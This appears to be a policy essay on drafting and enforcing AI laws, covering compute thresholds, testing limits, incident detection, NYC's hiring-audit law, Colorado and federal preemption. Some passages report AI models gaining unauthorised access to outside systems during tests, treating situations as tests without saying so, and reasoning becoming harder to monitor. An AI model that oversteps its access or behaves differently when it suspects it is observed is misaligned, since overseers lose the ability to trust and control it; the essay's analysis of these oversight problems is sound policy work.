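Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A developer knows the figure before release, and an outsider can estimate it from the number of chips and how long they ran, so the two figures will seldom differ by much. But training compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do, and it gets rougher as developers learn to train more efficiently. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a wide margin of error. At that rate, it falls to an eighth every two years.

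Suppose that a model trained with 10^26 operations in September 2025, when Governor Newsom signed SB 53, was just capable enough to worry legislators.

| Date | Operations needed for the same ability | California's line (10^26) | EU's line (10^25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 10^26 | At the line | Above |
| September 2027 | 1.25 × 10^25 | Below | Above |
| September 2029 | 1.6 × 10^24 | Below | Below |

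By 2029 a developer could build the worrying model with a sixty-fourth of the computing, and neither threshold would cover it. Computing is also getting cheaper, so the same thresholds will start to cover companies whose models no longer worry anyone. If the price of an operation halves every two years, a training run that cost $100 million in 2025 will cost $25 million in 2029. Lowering the thresholds would bring the worrying model back under the rules, along with even more companies whose models worry no one.

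SB 53's heaviest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Revenue is easy to audit, and the threshold spares small firms the paperwork, but revenue has little to do with how dangerous a company's AI is. A laboratory with rich investors and nothing yet on sale would be exempt from those duties.

A threshold based on use stays relevant longest, because being refused a loan by software matters as much to the applicant whether the model is large or small. The European Union's AI Act and Colorado's law both use such thresholds for decisions about jobs and credit. But laws on the same use can still differ greatly in scope. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, points out that California's new rules on automated decisions reach only businesses that the state's privacy law already covers, which may leave out many systems. Rules on use also miss dangers that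 arise inside a laboratory before a product is sold.

The obvious alternative, regulating models by what they can do, is difficult because capabilities are improving so quickly. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) measure how long a task can be, in terms of the hours a skilled person would need, for a model to complete it with a 50% success rate. That length is doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year, so a fixed capability threshold would be out of date even sooner than a compute threshold. They also report that capabilities are becoming harder to measure.

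A compute threshold is therefore best used to decide whose models get tested, and the results should determine what happens next. Someone also has to be able to change the threshold. The AI Act lets the European Commission do this and also bring a dangerous model below the threshold under the same rules, while California needs a new statute to make such changes. If drafters doubt that anyone will update the threshold, they could have it fall by a set amount each year unless a regulator chooses a different figure.

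### What a court can judge

The rule "Do not use a genetic test result to set a premium" specifies who must not do what, and with which document. A court has to decide whether the prohibited act happened. This can be hard to prove, and many GINA claims failed because the worker couldn't show that a manager had seen the genetic information, but both sides know what evidence would prove it.

"Be safe" requires a prediction about everything a model might do, for every user, in situations nobody has thought of. Testing can only sample those situations. If a model passes n independent tests without a failure, the highest failure rate p that is still reasonably consistent with the result (at 95 percent confidence) comes from

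(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

After 10,000 tests without a failure, the model could still fail 0.03 percent of the time. At a million requests a day, that would be 300 failures a day. This may be tolerable if a failure is a rude answer, but not if it is usable advice on making a weapon. Ruling out more than one failure a day would take about three million tests without a failure.

The formula also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use, and there is now direct evidence against this. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that turns a model's internal activity into text. The paper's pre-release audit of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found cases where the internal activity indicated that the model was treating the situation as a test, though its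 output did not mention this. Passing a test in those cases is weaker evidence of how the model will behave in ordinary use.

### What present tests can certify

Tests are better at finding danger than at ruling it out. If a model completes a cyberattack in a test, it can carry out cyberattacks. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have used the wrong prompt.

Tests of alignment have the same limit. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* reported an experiment in which Claude, working on its own, trained models to do better on public benchmarks for ten kinds of failure. It found fixes for all ten without making the models less capable. But Anthropic calls measuring the success of alignment research, as opposed to common failures such as deception, "enormously challenging". The experiment should also make drafters wary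 of writing a benchmark score into law, because if an AI system can raise the score on request, a developer can pass without fixing anything the benchmark leaves out.

Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, may offer partial help with this problem. The tool that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built consists of two language models. One describes in words a snapshot of the target model's internal activity, recorded as numbers, and the other tries to reconstruct those numbers from the description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but doesn't explicitly reward faithful descriptions. The descriptions were still informative, and the researchers checked their audit findings with other methods. AI agents equipped with the tool also did better than the alternatives at investigating a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. An inspector could use the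 tool to decide where to look, but could not certify a model on the basis of a reassuring description.

Anthropic's own interpretability team is similarly cautious. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey wrote that the team had moved away from trying to explain models completely and towards safety work that should produce results within 6 to 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. The older method of reading what a model writes as it reasons may be getting less effective. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning,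 and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Lindsey also writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lawmakers therefore could not assume that a model that behaves well as a customer-service assistant will behave well as an agent with access to a company's servers.

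| Wording of the duty | What an inspector would check | Can present methods settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| Do not ask applicants about relatives' illnesses | The form | Yes |
| Publish a yearly bias audit of hiring software | The employer's website | Only if the inspector knows the employer uses such software |
| Keep records of what AI agents do online | The records | Mostly, if the inspector can look for missing ones |
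| Do not release a model that completes a named dangerous task in testing | The test results | Partly, because weak testing can hide the ability |
| Make sure the model is aligned | No agreed evidence | No |

Drafters who want aligned models can require steps that make misalignment easier to find, such as testing, record-keeping and outside inspection, and can forbid release after specified results. Critics say this rewards paperwork, and a company could indeed take every step and still release a dangerous model. But a duty to make the model aligned would not stop that company either if nobody could judge whether it had complied, and the required records would at least help investigators afterwards.

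### Who can detect a breach

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Anthropic found these incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed a fourth incident, from January, because Anthropic had overlooked a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff noticed the missing set in August while gathering material to share with METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged by a first pass. It found no other case as serious.

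Anthropic deserves credit for publishing its own mistake, but it held the records and wanted to find every incident, and it still missed one for seven months. A company that preferred not to know could have missed all four. SB 53's deadline for reporting a critical safety incident runs from its discovery, so a company that doesn't look for incidents has none to report. Drafters can fix this by requiring developers to keep records for a set period, search them on a schedule, and let an outsider choose some of what they search.

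Outside evaluators currently see only what their agreements allow. METR's October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on the risk report itself. According to the review, Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing. METR's evaluators had much better access for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to give its main conclusions about risk and to disclose that it had relied on redacted evidence. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing, but they can't check whether METR interpreted it correctly, and METR says that much of it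 had several plausible interpretations.

Anthropic's reason is fair, and a better contract would not remove it. A regulator could examine the same evidence under a legal duty to keep it secret, as tax inspectors do with company accounts. That works only if the regulator has staff who know what to look for.

### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144, one of the first American laws on AI in hiring, is the best available test of whether such laws change what companies do. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, an employer may use an "automated employment decision tool" only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the audit and notified candidates that the tool is being used. The city enacted the law in 2021, and the department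 began enforcing it on 5 July 2023 after two delays.

The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. In an example from *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, so the women's impact ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratio but sets no minimum.

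For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students look for the audits in October and November 2023. Each student searched for up to half an hour per employer, as a determined job seeker might.

| Employers searched | Number | Posted an audit | Posted a notice to candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| No New York City job advertised at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
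| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Only 11 employers had posted both an audit and a notice that met the researchers' reading of the law. The sample came mostly from firms that hire Cornell graduates, so other sectors may differ. In a longer search that took hundreds of hours, Gerchick and colleagues had found more audits by November 2024, 116 in 44 reports, but no sign of wide compliance. The audits covered about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies, although an industry report found that more than 98 percent of those companies use software to track applicants, which often includes automated screening.

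These counts do not show that 95 percent of employers broke the law. Wright and colleagues call the situation "null compliance", because someone who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer needed one. They list seven possible reasons:

- The employer does not use such a tool.
- It uses one but has not heard of the law.
- It has decided that its tool falls outside the law.
- It is still looking for an auditor.
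- It has an audit but has chosen not to publish it.
- It sends the notice to candidates by email or post.
- It has published the documents somewhere hard to find.

The law's definition of a covered tool makes the third reason easy to use. The department's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two firms could therefore use the same software and only one would need an audit. Of 26 employers who answered the researchers' follow-up, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One of the other three used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs, an effect that a count of audits would not show.

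There is also some evidence for the fifth reason. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. But when Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed auditors, some said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. An employer with a bad result has good reason not to publish. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single violation, while a published ratio of 0.6 could help a rejected candidate win a discrimination case worth much more.

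Missing data can also make audit results look better than they should. In the example above, suppose another 20 applicants left their sex blank, all were women, and none advanced. The women's true selection rate would be 40 ÷ 120, and the ratio would drop from 0.8 to 0.67. Gerchick and colleagues found that many of the audited tools could have ratios below 0.8 once missing data is accounted for.

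The city found very little of this. The New York State Comptroller examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. State auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. The department depended on complaints, but 75 percent of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. It also hadn't consulted the city's technology office. DLA Piper reports that the department has agreed to most of the auditors' recommendations.

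Like GINA's small number of cases, the city's low count could have reflected deterrence, little wrongdoing or undetected breaches. State auditors then repeated the city's checks, and their result shows that the low count reflected the quality of the city's checking more than employers' conduct. Nobody has repeated such checks for GINA. Breaches are also more likely to stay hidden under Local Law 144, because an applicant can read a question about her mother's cancer but cannot see how much weight a manager gave a computer's score. Requiring every large employer to file a yearly statement, even if only a signed "we use no such tool", would give inspectors the list they lack and make a false denial an offence they could prove.

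### Who can sue, and what the offender pays

Local Law 144 gives job seekers no private right of action, and the main European and American AI laws also leave enforcement to public authorities. Public enforcement makes sense for duties about catastrophic risk, because a developer's failure to publish its safety framework doesn't immediately injure anyone, and a lawsuit after someone is injured comes too late. Employees are better placed to notice such a failure, and SB 53 lets them sue if a developer punishes them for a protected report.

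The argument is weaker for hiring and lending, where each breach affects a person who could sue. The Illinois genetic privacy suits show that a right to sue for fixed damages can work even when a regulator is inactive, though the damages need a cap.

Where only one official can sue, that official's priorities determine how the law is enforced. Colorado's attorney general has said that enforcement will at first focus on "egregious and intentional violations". An employer that forgets to notify applicants may reasonably conclude that it is unlikely to be sued next year.

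The size of the penalty also matters. Suppose a developer with annual revenue of $10 billion would save $20 million by breaking a rule, and one breach in ten is discovered. California's maximum of $1 million per violation gives an expected fine of $100,000, while the AI Act's maximum of 3 percent of worldwide revenue gives $30 million. Only the AI Act's expected fine exceeds the saving. The real difference is probably smaller, because regulators seldom impose the maximum, one scheme may involve many violations, and bad publicity can cost more than the fine.

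### What is in force in December 2026

| Law | Who enforces it | Highest penalty | Start date | What has changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | The European Commission, which can demand documents and test models | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 | Started on time |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | National authorities | The same; 7% or €35 million for banned uses | Originally August 2026 | In May 2026 negotiators agreed to postpone most duties to December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products to August 2028 |
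| California's SB 53 | The state attorney general | $1 million per violation | January 2026 | Started on time |
| New York's RAISE Act | The state attorney general, with a new office for oversight | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | January 2027 | Rewritten before it started; the first version had fines of $10 million and $30 million |
| Colorado's AI Act of 2024 | The state attorney general | $20,000 per violation | Originally February 2026, then June 2026 | Repealed in May 2026 without ever taking effect |
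| Colorado's replacement, SB 26-189 | The state attorney general | $20,000 per violation | January 2027 | Rules still in draft in October 2026 |

Colorado's first law would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI systems that make important decisions about people, and to assess the systems' effects. Governor Jared Polis signed its replacement on 14 May 2026, as LawFuel's *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act* (2026) reports. The new law relies mainly on notifying the people affected and gives them some right to human review. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, complained that it drops "many important safety and testing requirements".

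It is less clear whether the new law will be enforced from January. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reports that enforcement is suspended because xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued over the earlier act. But the attorney general's October draft kept the January date, and business groups were still asking for more time at the end of that month, which suggests they did not expect the suspension to last.

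### What federal override has done

Federal override had not displaced any of these state laws by the end of November 2026. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. President Trump then tried to act without Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) sets out the steps:

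- **December 2025:** An executive order told the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money.
- **March 2026:** The White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".
- **July 2026:** The Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed statement that federal law displaces laws like Colorado's where they conflict.

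None of these is a statute, and EPIC argues that neither a president nor the commission can cancel a state law. Federal pressure may still have weakened Colorado's first act. The Justice Department joined the challenge to it, and the legislature replaced it before any court had ruled. However, Colorado had already postponed the act in August 2025, months before the executive order, so local opposition also played a part. Other states continued to regulate AI. According to Mills, a Connecticut law that took effect in October 2026 requires employers to disclose whether AI played a part in mass layoffs.

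A federal statute would threaten state laws more. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would have overridden state laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. Their bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from placing new obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting, the subjects that SB 53 and the RAISE Act mostly cover. The bill exempts rules for companies that use AI, so Colorado's law and Local Law 144 would be much safer.

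On 19 November Trahan proposed a different version, in which federal law would set a floor and more protective state laws would survive. GINA worked this way, so Illinois could keep its stronger law. Democrats take control of the House in January, which improves the proposal's chances there. But a floor leaves companies with different rules in different states, the main complaint of those who want one national standard. It also invites disputes over which law is "more protective" when one has higher fines and the other covers more companies.

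### Whether to wait

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which led the opposition to GINA's employment rules, makes a reasonable case for delay in Colorado. Writing for the Chamber, Crenshaw (2026) argues in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that companies will see the final rules only shortly before they must obey them, that the state has not estimated the cost, and that a promise of lenient enforcement is not binding. The Chamber wants at least twelve months after the final rules, a grace period, or staged dates with the most important duties first. Technology and banking groups made similar objections, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. The European postponement had a comparable reason, since the technical standards companies would use to show compliance were late. GINA gave employers 18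 months to comply.

The case against delay is that legislators often use the extra time to weaken a law. Colorado postponed its first act to improve it and ended up repealing it. Waiting also doesn't guarantee better preparation. New York City's employers had about 18 months between the enactment of the city's law and the start of enforcement, but four months after enforcement began, hardly any had posted an audit. During any delay, the people whom the software wrongly rejects get no protection. If the recent trend holds, the tasks that frontier models can complete will become ten times longer during a one-year delay.

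Staged start dates meet most of the objections on both sides. Incident reporting and record-keeping are cheap enough to start at once. Duties that depend on an unfinished standard can wait for it, as long as the statute sets a final date when they take effect even if the standard isn't ready. Without that date, a company that dislikes the rule has an incentive to delay the standard.

The same thinking applies to reviews. The AI Act requires the Commission to evaluate the whole act by August 2029 and every four years after that, with more frequent reviews of some parts. A four-year cycle suits Australia's insurers, whose business changes slowly, better than it suits AI developers. A yearly review of the thresholds and required tests would be more useful, and the statute should specify what happens if nobody carries it out. For example, the compute threshold could fall automatically and exemptions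 could lapse, so that developers would want the review to take place.
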